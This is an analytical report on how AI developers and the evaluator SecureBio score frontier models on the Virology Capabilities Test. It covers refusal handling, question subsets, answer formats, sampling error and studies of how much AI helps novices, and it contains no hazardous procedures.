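SecureBio's scores for the first three models are within about two and a half points of OpenAI's own when both exclude Astra's refusals. But in the published figures, OpenAI's unadjusted scores rose by only two points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio's rose by about six. Most of that difference comes from how each organization counts Astra's refusals. OpenAI's raw figures therefore probably understate how much the models improved at virology in 2026.

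In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and modestly higher on the test about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in the model's biological abilities.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are at the top of SecureBio's VCT chart, both at around 60% with no clear gap between them. Claude and OpenAI models rarely have scores from the same tester on the same questions, as they do here.

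### The 100th expert percentile

GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who took the VCT, which puts it at the 100th expert percentile. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that percentile and the second from any company, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A year earlier, o3 had outscored 34 of the 36 experts.

GPT-5.5's accuracy of 52.0% was the highest SecureBio had recorded at the time, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have reached the 100th percentile with a lower accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored every expert, so it has the same percentile as GPT-5.5 although its accuracy is about two points higher. The expert percentile can no longer separate the leading models, and only accuracy can show further improvement.

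A percentile of 100 also doesn't always mean that a model outscored every expert. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile but noted that one expert had done better. That expert had answered only two questions in their own field, which is probably too few to base a model's rank on.

### How SecureBio corrects for refusals

SecureBio's current VCT charts show refusal-corrected scores, which leave out the questions a model refused.

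Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions but refuses ten. If those ten are no easier or harder than the rest, it gets 54 of the other 90 right. Counting refusals as wrong gives 54%, which is too low. Leaving refusals out gives the correct score, $54/90 = 60\%$.

The correction works less well if a model refuses a particular kind of question. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions are routine and 40 are sensitive, and the model would score 58% if it answered them all, with 42 of the routine ones and 16 of the sensitive ones right. If it refuses all the sensitive questions, its corrected score is $42/60 = 70\%$, which is 12 points higher. OpenAI's method of counting refusals as correct would give 82%, and Reflection's method of counting them as wrong would give 42%. None of the three methods gives 58%, because nobody can tell from the refusals how the model would have done on those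 questions.

Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is modelled on the VCT but covers viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. On the few questions it did answer, Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5, which answered nearly everything and got 64.7%. If refusals had counted as wrong, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%. It may well have answered the least sensitive questions, which may also have been easier, so its higher score is almost no evidence that it knew more about these viruses than GPT-5.5.

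GPT-5.4 also beat GPT-5.5 on this test, after refusing 35% of the questions. That comparison is more informative because GPT-5.4 answered the other 65%. If refusals were counted as wrong, though, it could have scored at most 65%.

On World-Class Biology, the order of the models depends on whether refused questions are excluded or counted as wrong. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%, both ahead of GPT-5.5 at 53.2%. The two older models each refused about 16% of the questions, so counting refusals as wrong would lower their scores to about 48% and 47%. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and would still score at least 50.6%, ahead of both.

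SecureBio deals with refusals partly by marking the affected results. In its GPT-5.5 report, it plotted a model's point as semi-transparent if the model had refused more than a quarter of a test, and added a warning sign if it had refused more than 90%. It also claimed a record score for GPT-5.5 on molecular biology only among models that had answered more than half the questions, because Opus 4 had scored higher on the minority it answered.

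Models have less reason to refuse questions on the VCT than on the human pathogen test, since SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material when it wrote the VCT questions. GPT-5.5 refused none of them, so its score of 52.0% would be the same under any of the three methods. Correcting for refusals matters more for a model like Claude Opus 5.5, if SecureBio tested it with its public filters on.

A refusal-corrected score also does not measure the help an ordinary user gets. SecureBio says its figures for GPT-6.2 Astra cover the questions the model answered, not the help available from the public product with its safeguards in place.

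### Four versions of one model

SecureBio's chart has four points for GPT-6.2 Astra, between about 59% and 62%. All four come from the same checkpoint with different safeguards. SecureBio had access to a version without the biology filters, a "railfree" (helpful-only) version that OpenAI never released, and versions with the full safeguards of the public product.

The four versions should know about the same amount of virology, so the three-point spread among them gives an idea of how much a score can vary for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Some versions may have refused particular questions because of their safeguards, which would change the set of questions SecureBio uses to calculate the corrected score. Training a model to refuse may also slightly affect its other answers, and some of the spread is probably chance.

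The gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is about as large as the spread among the four GPT-6.2 Astra versions. All four scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably somewhat better at the test. The improvement could be anywhere from one to four points, depending on which version is compared. The nine-point rise since GPT-5.5 is too large for differences between versions to explain.

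### VCT-v2 and shortcuts

SecureBio describes VCT-v2 as a "more shortcut-resistant" version of the test. It does not name the shortcuts in its summary of the GPT-6.2 Astra results, but research on other multiple-choice tests gives examples of possible shortcuts.

A shortcut is any way of finding the right answer without the knowledge the question is supposed to test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, looks for shortcuts by showing a model only the answer options. In one of its examples, a soda can is the only drink-related item in a list that also contains styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the odd one out. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, since the other items are hard to recycle, and answer that question. *BenchMarker* counts only the first case as a shortcut, and has the model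 guess the missing question to tell the two apart.

Models can also answer some biology test questions from the answer options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, gave three models the options from WMDP's biology questions without the questions themselves. All three chose the right option for the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test. Three independent blind guesses among four options would all be right only about 1.6% of the time, so the options must have contained clues to the answers.

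The VCT's format offers some protection against guessing from clues, because a clue that reveals one true statement is not enough for an exact match. Clues could still help if, for example, the true statements tend to be longer or more cautiously worded than the false ones. A test-taker can also infer that at least one of two contradictory statements is false. In an image question, the text alone might reveal what the picture shows.

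The number of image questions may have dropped because SecureBio removed those that models could answer without looking at the picture. It could also have dropped because the revision mainly targeted unclear images or disputed answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original and revised versions of the test, and GPT-6 Astra scored roughly three points lower on each. If these models had relied heavily on shortcuts, they should have done worse on the revised version.

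A simplified calculation shows how large the effect might have been. On the original test, 61% is about 196 correct answers out of 322. Suppose SecureBio had just dropped 43 questions to reach 279, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had used shortcuts to get 90% of those 43 right. Its score on the remaining questions would be

$$\frac{196 - 0.9 \times 43}{279} \approx 56\%.$$

The actual drop in score, if any, was much smaller than five points. The simplest explanation is that shortcuts contributed little to these models' scores on the original VCT. SecureBio may also have removed questions with wrong or disputed answers at the same time. That would have raised the models' scores and could have hidden a loss from closing the shortcuts.

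This evidence comes from two very strong models, and weaker models may have relied more on clues in the wording. Reflection's results are somewhat reassuring, since open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 still scored more than twice as high as the experts on the text questions of VCT-v2.

### The expert baseline of 21.6%

On SecureBio's chart for GPT-6.2 Astra, the expert line is at 21.6%, but the experts' published average was 22.1%. The new version of the questions does not obviously explain the difference, because the chart shows the original VCT. SecureBio's accompanying text does not explain it either.

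The new figure may be a median, whereas the 22.1% is a mean. SecureBio writes in the same report that GPT-6.2 Astra far exceeded the "median human expert baselines". It also compares models with the median expert on its molecular biology and human pathogen tests, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The median could be slightly below the mean if a few virologists did much better than the rest.

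SecureBio may instead have recalculated the mean. With only 36 experts, a small correction would be enough. If it had excluded one person who scored about 40%, the average of the other 35 would be

$$\frac{36 \times 22.1 - 39.6}{35} = 21.6.$$

Changes to a few answer keys could have the same effect. SecureBio might also have recalculated the baseline for VCT-v2 and used it on both charts, which would fit the experts' 21.1% score on the revised text questions.

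The half-point difference doesn't affect any conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores almost 40 points above either figure. But someone comparing a new chart with an old system card could mistake the change for new evidence about the experts.

### SecureBio's independence and its ties to developers

SecureBio wrote the VCT, supplies it to AI companies and tests their models with it. It has published the rules it follows to stay independent in these roles. These rules build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI.

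SecureBio asks the developer to cover the costs of some assessments and takes no money for others. It says it discloses the arrangement in every public report and never accepts funding that depends on the results. It does not let developers control its research. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavourable.

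SecureBio's contracts forbid developers from training models on the questions. SecureBio also keeps a holdout set of questions that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the shared ones. A model trained on the shared questions would do suspiciously well on them. SecureBio's tests also contain canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find.

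Some of this protection is weaker for the VCT than for SecureBio's private tests. When SecureBio runs a private test, it withholds the answers and reports only summary figures, so the developer cannot target particular questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run the VCT in-house and need the answer key to grade it. For the shared questions, SecureBio has to rely on the contracts and on the comparison with its holdout set.

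SecureBio works especially closely with OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI ran modified open-weight models on biology tests, some of which it had obtained in collaboration with SecureBio, including the VCT, the molecular biology test and World-Class Biology. SecureBio also depends on OpenAI for early access to new models. It had one week with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints, and it delivered its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access.

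SecureBio has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. Its mission may give it the opposite incentive, because high scores support its argument that AI needs stronger biological safeguards. Neither incentive is likely to affect a VCT score much, since the answer key is fixed and OpenAI's own results are close to SecureBio's. SecureBio has more discretion over which versions of a model it includes and how it describes the results. It says that it keeps control of its methods and conclusions, publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate, and corrects mistakes when it finds them.

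## Whether the published scores can rank the models

If the developers' scores are taken at face value, Grok 4.6 ranks first with 67.4%, followed by Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Beam. The table gives the latest score from each developer's cards described above, along with its test conditions. "Not stated" means the card leaves the detail out.

| Developer and model | Score (%) | Questions | Images | Format | Model variant | Refusals | Human comparison |
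|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 | 67.4 | Not stated | Probably ("multimodal") | Not stated | Final model, production safeguards off | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58 | Not stated | Yes | Multiple-response | Unclear (final or helpful-only snapshot) | Not stated | 22.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 55.8 | 322 | Yes | Multiple-response | Not stated | Wrong (63.1% if counted as correct) | 31% |
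| Reflection, Beam | 52.0 | 107, from VCT-v2 | No | Multiple-response | Released model | Wrong | 21.1% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Chart only | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

No two rows in the table are known to match. Gemini 3 Pro cannot be ranked because Google DeepMind published no score for it. The last column affects how impressive a score looks, but not the score itself.

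### How much the choice of questions can move a score

Imagine a model that gets 65% of the text questions right but only 50% of the image questions. On the original test, with 101 text questions and 221 image questions, it scores

$$\frac{101 \times 65 + 221 \times 50}{322} = 54.7\%.$$

The model scores 65% on the text-only subset, ten points higher than on the full test. This difference does not measure its knowledge of virology. Questions with images make up 69% of the test, so the text-only score exceeds the full score by about 0.69 times the difference between the model's scores on text-only questions and questions with images.

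The 15-point gap between text and image questions is hypothetical, and real gaps may be smaller. If xAI lowered Grok 4's score from 60% to 55% because it added image questions, Grok 4 scored about seven points higher on text questions than on image questions.

The choice of questions can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model that gets 58% of both the image questions and the text-only questions right would score about three points higher than the first on the full test but seven points lower on the text-only subset. Both results would be valid, because the second model would be more useful to a virologist who wants help with photographs of cells, and the first to one who only types descriptions.

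Several developers have used only the text questions, including xAI in 2025 and Reflection. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a coding model from Meta, also used this 101-question subset for every model it compared.

### Refusals, answer format and model variant

Suppose that the invented model refuses 7% of the questions, about as many as GPT-6 Astra did, and that those questions are as hard as the rest. If the tester leaves refusals out, the model still scores 54.7% on the full test. If refusals count as wrong, it scores $0.93 \times 54.7 = 50.9\%$.

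If refusals count as wrong answers, they lower a model's score by the refusal rate multiplied by its score on the questions it answered. A model that refused a fifth of the test and scored about 55% on the rest would lose about 11 points.

These effects can add up. One developer could report 65% for the invented model by using only the text questions and leaving out refusals, while another could report 50.9% by using all the questions and counting refusals as wrong. The two scores for the same model would be about 14 points apart, and only Grok 4.6 and Beam are further apart in the table.

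Answer format can matter even more. o3 scored 15 points lower on the multiple-response version of the test than on the single-answer version, and o1 scored 24 points lower. The model variant seems to matter less. Reporting the best of five equally good snapshots might add about two points, and the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested differed by about three.

### Chance error from the choice of questions

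Chance would affect the scores even if every developer used the same settings. The 322 questions are a sample of the troubleshooting problems that SecureBio's virologists could have written. A different set of equally hard questions would have raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, it is

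$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points on the 322-question test and 4.7 points on the 107 text questions of VCT-v2. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 55% to 65% on the full test and from 51% to 69% on the text questions.

The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error in both. For two models near 60%, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points on the full 322-question test and 6.7 points on the 107 text questions. A gap therefore has to be roughly eight points on the full test, or 13 on the text questions, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. These thresholds assume no information about which questions each model got right.

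### What SecureBio's ± 0.3% covers

SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. The formula above gives a standard error of 2.8 points, about nine times as large. SecureBio does not define the ± 0.3%, but it can hardly include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

GPT-5.5's figure of 0.3 points makes sense only as a measure of how much its average would change if it answered the same questions again. Even wrongly treating the 3,220 answers from ten runs as answers to 3,220 different questions would give a standard error of 0.9 points. If 0.3 is a standard error from ten runs, a single run typically differed from the average by about one point, or three questions, so GPT-5.5 must have answered most of the questions either consistently right or consistently wrong.

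SecureBio's results on World-Class Biology also suggest that the reported margins reflect variation between runs rather than the choice of questions. It reported 56.2% ± 0.8% for GPT-5.2 and 63.2% ± 3.8% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the same 96 questions. The error from the choice of questions would be about five points for both. SecureBio may have run the Pro model fewer times, perhaps because of its cost, which would explain its larger margin.

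SecureBio could shrink the 0.3 further by running the test again. To shrink the 2.8, it would have to write more questions.

### Comparing two models question by question

When two models take the same test, the choice of questions affects both scores in much the same way. If the test happens to include many questions that suit both models, both scores rise and the difference between them barely changes. Treating the scores as independent ignores this and makes the comparison less precise than it could be.

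A better method uses only the questions on which the models disagree. Let $a$ be the number that only Model A got right and $b$ the number that only Model B got right. Then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{a-b}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{a+b}}{N}.$$

Suppose model A gets 193 of 322 questions right and model B gets 180, or about 60% and 56%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 3.9 points, about the size of the difference itself, which is weak evidence that A is better. But suppose the models' results differed on only 29 questions, and A was right on 21 of those. The standard error is then 1.7 points. McNemar's test treats each of the 29 questions as a coin toss between equally good models, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

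If the models had disagreed on 101 questions, with A right on 57 and B right on the other 44, the percentages would be the same. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time, so the order would remain in doubt. A reader with only the two percentages cannot tell which case applies.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card compares the model with GPT-5.3 Instant on safety tests and puts an asterisk beside changes that are statistically significant under McNemar's test. The drop in the sexual content score from 0.857 to 0.806 has an asterisk, but the larger drop in the hate score, from 0.904 to 0.827, does not. The categories may contain different numbers of prompts, which would also affect the result, but the example shows that the size of a gap can be a poor guide to its significance.

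Questions that two models both get right or both get wrong don't help rank them, and there may be many such questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, used item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but that a set of harder tasks still separates models. If the VCT is similar, the order of the best models depends on a minority of its questions.

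A developer could publish $a$ and $b$ for two of its models without revealing any of the questions. None of the cards described above does this for the VCT.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in one card

SpaceXAI reports 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6. Both scores are in the same card, so the testing procedure was presumably the same, and most of the problems above don't apply.

The scores also contain a clue about the number of questions, which SpaceXAI does not give. On a 322-question test, 211 correct answers make 65.5% and 217 make 67.4%. No whole number of correct answers out of 101, 107 or 279 rounds to 65.5%. If SpaceXAI ran the test once and scored every question, it therefore used the original full test, images included. (An average of several runs could produce almost any decimal. OpenAI's 55.78% must be such an average, because 179 correct answers out of 322 give 55.59% and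 180 give 55.90%.)

On this reading, Grok 4.6 got six more questions right than Grok 4.5. If it got six right that Grok 4.5 missed, and missed none that Grok 4.5 got right, equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If those counts were seven and one, the figure would be 7%, above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. It rises further as the models differ on more questions, and two models with different training almost certainly differ on more than eight of 322 hard questions. The VCT scores therefore do not establish that Grok 4.6 is better at virology.

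The other results in the card are mixed. Grok 4.6 improved from 71.1% to 80.7% on a group of practical LAB-Bench questions but fell from 87.0% to 79.6% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. SpaceXAI describes the virology result as "a small VCT uptick", which seems about right.

The same problem affects the open-weight models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. GLM-5.2's lead of 4.4 points over Beam amounts to fewer than five questions per run, though it looks more convincing than the gap between the two Groks. If two equally capable models got different results on five questions in a single run, the same model would be right on all five about 6% of the time by chance, so the scores don't justify ranking GLM-5.2 above Beam either.

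### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in SecureBio's runs

SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54%, a difference of roughly six questions. Whether this difference justifies ranking one model above the other depends on what the ranking is meant to show.

If Sol's average is as steady as GPT-5.5's, variation between runs produces an error of only about 0.4 points in the difference between their scores, far less than the two-point gap. Sol therefore very probably gets more of these particular 322 questions right, provided that SecureBio used equivalent settings for both models.

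It is much less clear that Sol would score higher on a new set of virology questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, they are only half a standard error apart. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but Sol's net lead is only six questions. Even if the models' results differed on just 30 questions, that lead would be only 1.1 standard errors. SecureBio has the individual answers and could calculate how precise the comparison is.

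Larger gaps in SecureBio's runs do justify ranking one model above another. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in November 2026, nine points (29 questions) more than GPT-5.5 scored in April. That gap is about 2.3 standard errors even without a question-by-question comparison, and SecureBio tested both models without OpenAI's biology filters. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore very likely better at this kind of problem, not just on the questions SecureBio chose.

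A ranking of models on the VCT may not hold for other areas of biology. According to OpenAI, SecureBio measured GPT-6 Astra at 57.8% on the VCT, nearly four points above Sol. The two scored almost the same on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with 65.9% for Astra and 66.5% for Sol. Sol led on World-Class Biology by 67.6% to 61.6%.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in different cards

Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI reports 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies used the multiple-response format and included images, which makes this the most comparable pair of developers in the table. The scores are 2.2 points apart, and the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points if Anthropic used all 322 questions.

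Leaving out Astra's refusals raises its score to about 60% and moves it ahead of Mythos 5.1, which scored 58%. Anthropic may have tested a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 that refused very little, in which case this would be the fairer comparison. But if the 58% came from the final version, it might also need correcting for refusals.

The two-point difference between Mythos 5.1 and Astra is too small to rank them. When Anthropic retested its own models after updating its testing software in September 2026, one Claude model's score rose three points and another's fell four.

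SecureBio's runs of newer models are a better basis for comparing the two companies. But the near-tie between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the models are equal, since a real difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

### How public league tables hide these differences

Public league tables usually give only a model name and a percentage for each result. Of the ten scores that TakeOverBench lists, seven match SecureBio's launch results, and the other three, for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, match Anthropic's later system cards.

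As a result, every model in the table that was released after the launch results is a Claude model, with one apparent exception. TakeOverBench gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a release date of July 2025, but its 38% matches a score that SecureBio had published three months earlier, so the score must belong to an earlier version. The table omits GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 ranks first in the table, but the table cannot show whether it was the best model available when it came out in November 2025.

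Some places in the table depend on a difference of one point, such as o3 (44%) ranking above Opus 4.1 (43%). Chance alone could reverse that order, and because different testers produced the two scores, the real gap could be larger than one point.

The aggregator LLM Stats has a VCT leaderboard, but it can't rank the models because it lists only one, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 61.0%. LLM Stats marks the result as self-reported and describes the VCT as a text benchmark, although the abstract on the same page calls the questions multimodal. It last updated the page in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had already published exact scores for several models.

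SecureBio's dashboard avoids the worst of this problem because one organisation tests all the models. Even there, the vertical order of two nearby points is not a reliable ranking.

### Whether the largest gap survives

Someone could accept all these corrections and still argue that a reader can trust a large gap between scores, because small differences in procedure change the scores by only a few points. Ho and Berg value benchmarks because no other type of evaluation allows such easy numerical comparison across companies and over time.

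The largest gap in the table is between Grok 4.6 at 67.4% and Beam at 52.0%, a difference of 15.4 points.

The choice of questions does not explain the gap. Beam answered only text questions, so if it is weaker with images, its score on the full test would normally be lower and the gap wider. The newer version of the questions is not an obvious explanation either, since SecureBio measured GPT-6 Astra at 57.8% on the original test and 57.7% on VCT-v2.

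Refusals could explain a little of the gap, since the rough correction of Beam's score to about 54.7% would reduce it to 12.7 points. If Grok 4.6 answered all 322 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the corrected gap is still 2.3 standard errors. The argument for trusting large gaps therefore holds so far.

The answer format is a more serious problem, because SpaceXAI does not state it. In the tests of o1 and o3, the multiple-response scores were about 59% and 75% of the single-answer scores. If Grok 4.6's 67.4% is a single-answer score, the same ratios would put its multiple-response score between 40% and 51%, below Beam's. This range is rough, because a newer model's score might drop less in the harder format, but it puts the order in doubt.

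xAI's choice of human baseline for earlier Grok models points to the multiple-response format. On the other hand, Grok 4's published scores of 55% and 60% are close to o3's 59% in the single-answer format and well above o3's 44% in the multiple-response format. Grok 4 came out only three months after o3. It may simply have been much better at virology, but a difference in format would explain the numbers just as well.

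SecureBio's results are another reason to doubt a ranking based on the published scores. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's 57.8% was the highest VCT score SecureBio had observed. By then, SpaceXAI had published 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6. Either SecureBio had not yet run these models on the VCT, or they scored at least seven points lower when it did. If Grok 4.6 scored 57.8% or less under SecureBio's conditions, its lead over Beam would be small enough to be due to chance.

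Grok 4.6 is probably ahead of Beam if SpaceXAI used the multiple-response format. Otherwise, there is no good basis for ranking the two. A large gap between scores can still support a ranking when readers can estimate the effect of differences in testing, such as a known refusal rate or a known subset of questions, but not when a developer does not report a testing condition that could change the score by 15 points or more. SpaceXAI could resolve most of the uncertainty by adding a sentence about the answer format to its card.

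## What a score above the expert baseline shows

The published scores are a poor way to rank the leading models, but they all place those models well above the experts' average. AI Frontiers draws the strong conclusion from such results that public AI systems can help anyone who works with viruses, including people who intend harm, get past practical problems.

This argument assumes that models outscore virologists on the VCT and that the VCT measures practical troubleshooting. If both are true, models can give help that used to require an expert, and some people could misuse it. Both assumptions are fairly well supported. The argument is weakest where it infers that a person will succeed in a laboratory because a model answers questions well.

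### Models against virologists, alone and in teams

According to SecureBio, models first outscored the median virologist in February 2024. Scoring above the expert baseline no longer distinguishes current models from one another. Even open-weight models, which anyone can download, now exceed a similar baseline. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, every open-weight model Reflection tested outscored the experts on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and the weakest scored 48.3%.

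One objection is that the experts in the baseline had to work alone, which virologists rarely do. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute worked with SecureBio, includes a comparison with teams, presumably from the group study that Open Philanthropy funded. Five teams of virologists took the test, and OpenAI's o3 matched the best team in April 2025.

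At that time, o3 scored 43.8% on the full test. If the teams' questions were about as hard for o3 as the rest of the test, the best team scored at most about 44%. That could still be twice the average for a single expert, so working together may have helped the virologists a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored about 61%, so the best models are probably well ahead of the best team. But five teams are a small sample, and a team answering written questions cannot look at the cells again or run another control.

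The institute had also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, when AI would match the top team on the VCT. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

AI has reached the milestone, but 1.5% is not necessarily the experts' current estimate. The institute asked people who expected the milestone in the 2030s to imagine it happening in early 2026. Some of them may have pictured a world in which AI was also years ahead of schedule in everything else, including the parts of biology that the VCT leaves out.

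### Whether the questions measure practical troubleshooting

SecureBio asked some of the virologists who contributed to the test whether a model that matched their performance on its kind of problem would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using language models at work, so they were predicting gains from a tool they had not tried there.

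In their review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than the other two common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP. They find that many WMDP questions resemble science quiz questions. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the benchmark's makers inserted into published protocols, but a person planning an attack could look up the correct version. VCT questions, by contrast, come from real laboratory problems.

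The answer key is a more serious problem, because it records a consensus among a few virologists rather than the results of trying the solutions. On a few questions, models consistently give answers that conflict with the key. The key may be wrong, or the models may have learned the same misconception from the same papers. Only an experiment could settle which, because models trained on much the same text can agree and still be wrong.

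If the models are right about the disputed questions, their scores are too low, and the evidence that they can troubleshoot is stronger than it appears. Errors in the answer key also limit how high anyone can score. If one answer in ten were wrong, a flawless virologist would score only about 90%. In the summer of 2025, when the top score was 43.8%, nobody could be sure what that limit was. Scores have since reached about 61%, which makes it much less plausible that most of the answers still marked wrong are the experts' mistakes.

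Item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues used in their RAND analysis, can help to find both bad questions and questions that have become too easy. An ordinary percentage treats all questions alike. Item response theory instead gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (2025) describes two further properties of a question: its discrimination $a$, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and the chance $c$ of guessing the answer. A standard version of the model combines them as follows:

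$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

If guessing never works, a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. That chance rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty by more. A computer then finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit the record of who answered which question correctly.

Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 3, and the questions have a discrimination of 1 and can't be answered correctly by guessing. On an easy question (difficulty −2), the models succeed 98% and 99% of the time, so the result gives almost no evidence of which is better. On a hard question (difficulty 2.5), they succeed 38% and 62% of the time. The hard question provides more information for comparing the models than twenty of the easy ones.

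Ellison and colleagues found many biology tasks uninformative, like the easy question here. They also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk, which counts against the suspicion that scores are rising only because models are getting more of the easy questions right. But the link to real-world risk is theoretical. Item response theory can be used to identify which questions are hard for models, but not to measure what a person could do with the answers.

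The same method could help with disputed answer keys. On a sound question, stronger models should do better than weaker ones. If they do worse, the key may well be wrong. SecureBio has at least ten runs of every model on its VCT chart, which is the kind of data this check needs.

### Novices with a question to answer

A person without training might not know enough to ask a VCT question. SecureBio accepts this objection "to some degree", but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point where they would normally get stuck without an expert. The VCT covers the problems that virologists think are most likely to make people fail at that point.

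Zhang and colleagues tested part of this reply. Their ten participants without a science background got 5.1% of VCT questions right with only the internet and 27.7% right when they could also use several language models. The experts averaged about 22%. Each participant alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability between people had little effect on the comparison.

The study reports that, across all eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to roughly three and a half times its original level.

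The models would often have scored higher without the novices. The novices could use o3, which scored 43.8% by itself in SecureBio's launch results, 16 points more than they scored on their sample of questions. Most of them tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and a novice who overrules a model on a virology question is usually making a mistake, at least on a test.

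This result is good evidence that a novice can get expert-level answers from a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence that a novice could use one to fix a failing experiment, because a virologist had already written the question. The participants could copy it into the chat window without having to notice that something was wrong, decide which details mattered or take a useful photograph.

### Novices in the laboratory

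*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of how AI affects novices' laboratory work, a randomised trial run for the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The trial assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models for their results on biology benchmarks and provided them without the filters that block hazardous requests.

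The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three. The table shows these results alongside some from the question-based study.

| Task | Study | Without AI (%) | With AI (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
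| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Zhang and colleagues | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Long virology design task | Zhang and colleagues | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |
| Growing cells | Hong and colleagues | 55.3 | 68.8 | – |
| All three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 6.6 | 5.2 | – |

The trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion because so few people finished. A difference of one person therefore does not show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of 2.6 times.

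Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, although the difference in how many succeeded was not quite statistically significant.

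Both studies are consistent with AI helping novices, but the gain was more than fivefold on VCT questions and modest in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes this difference as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

 

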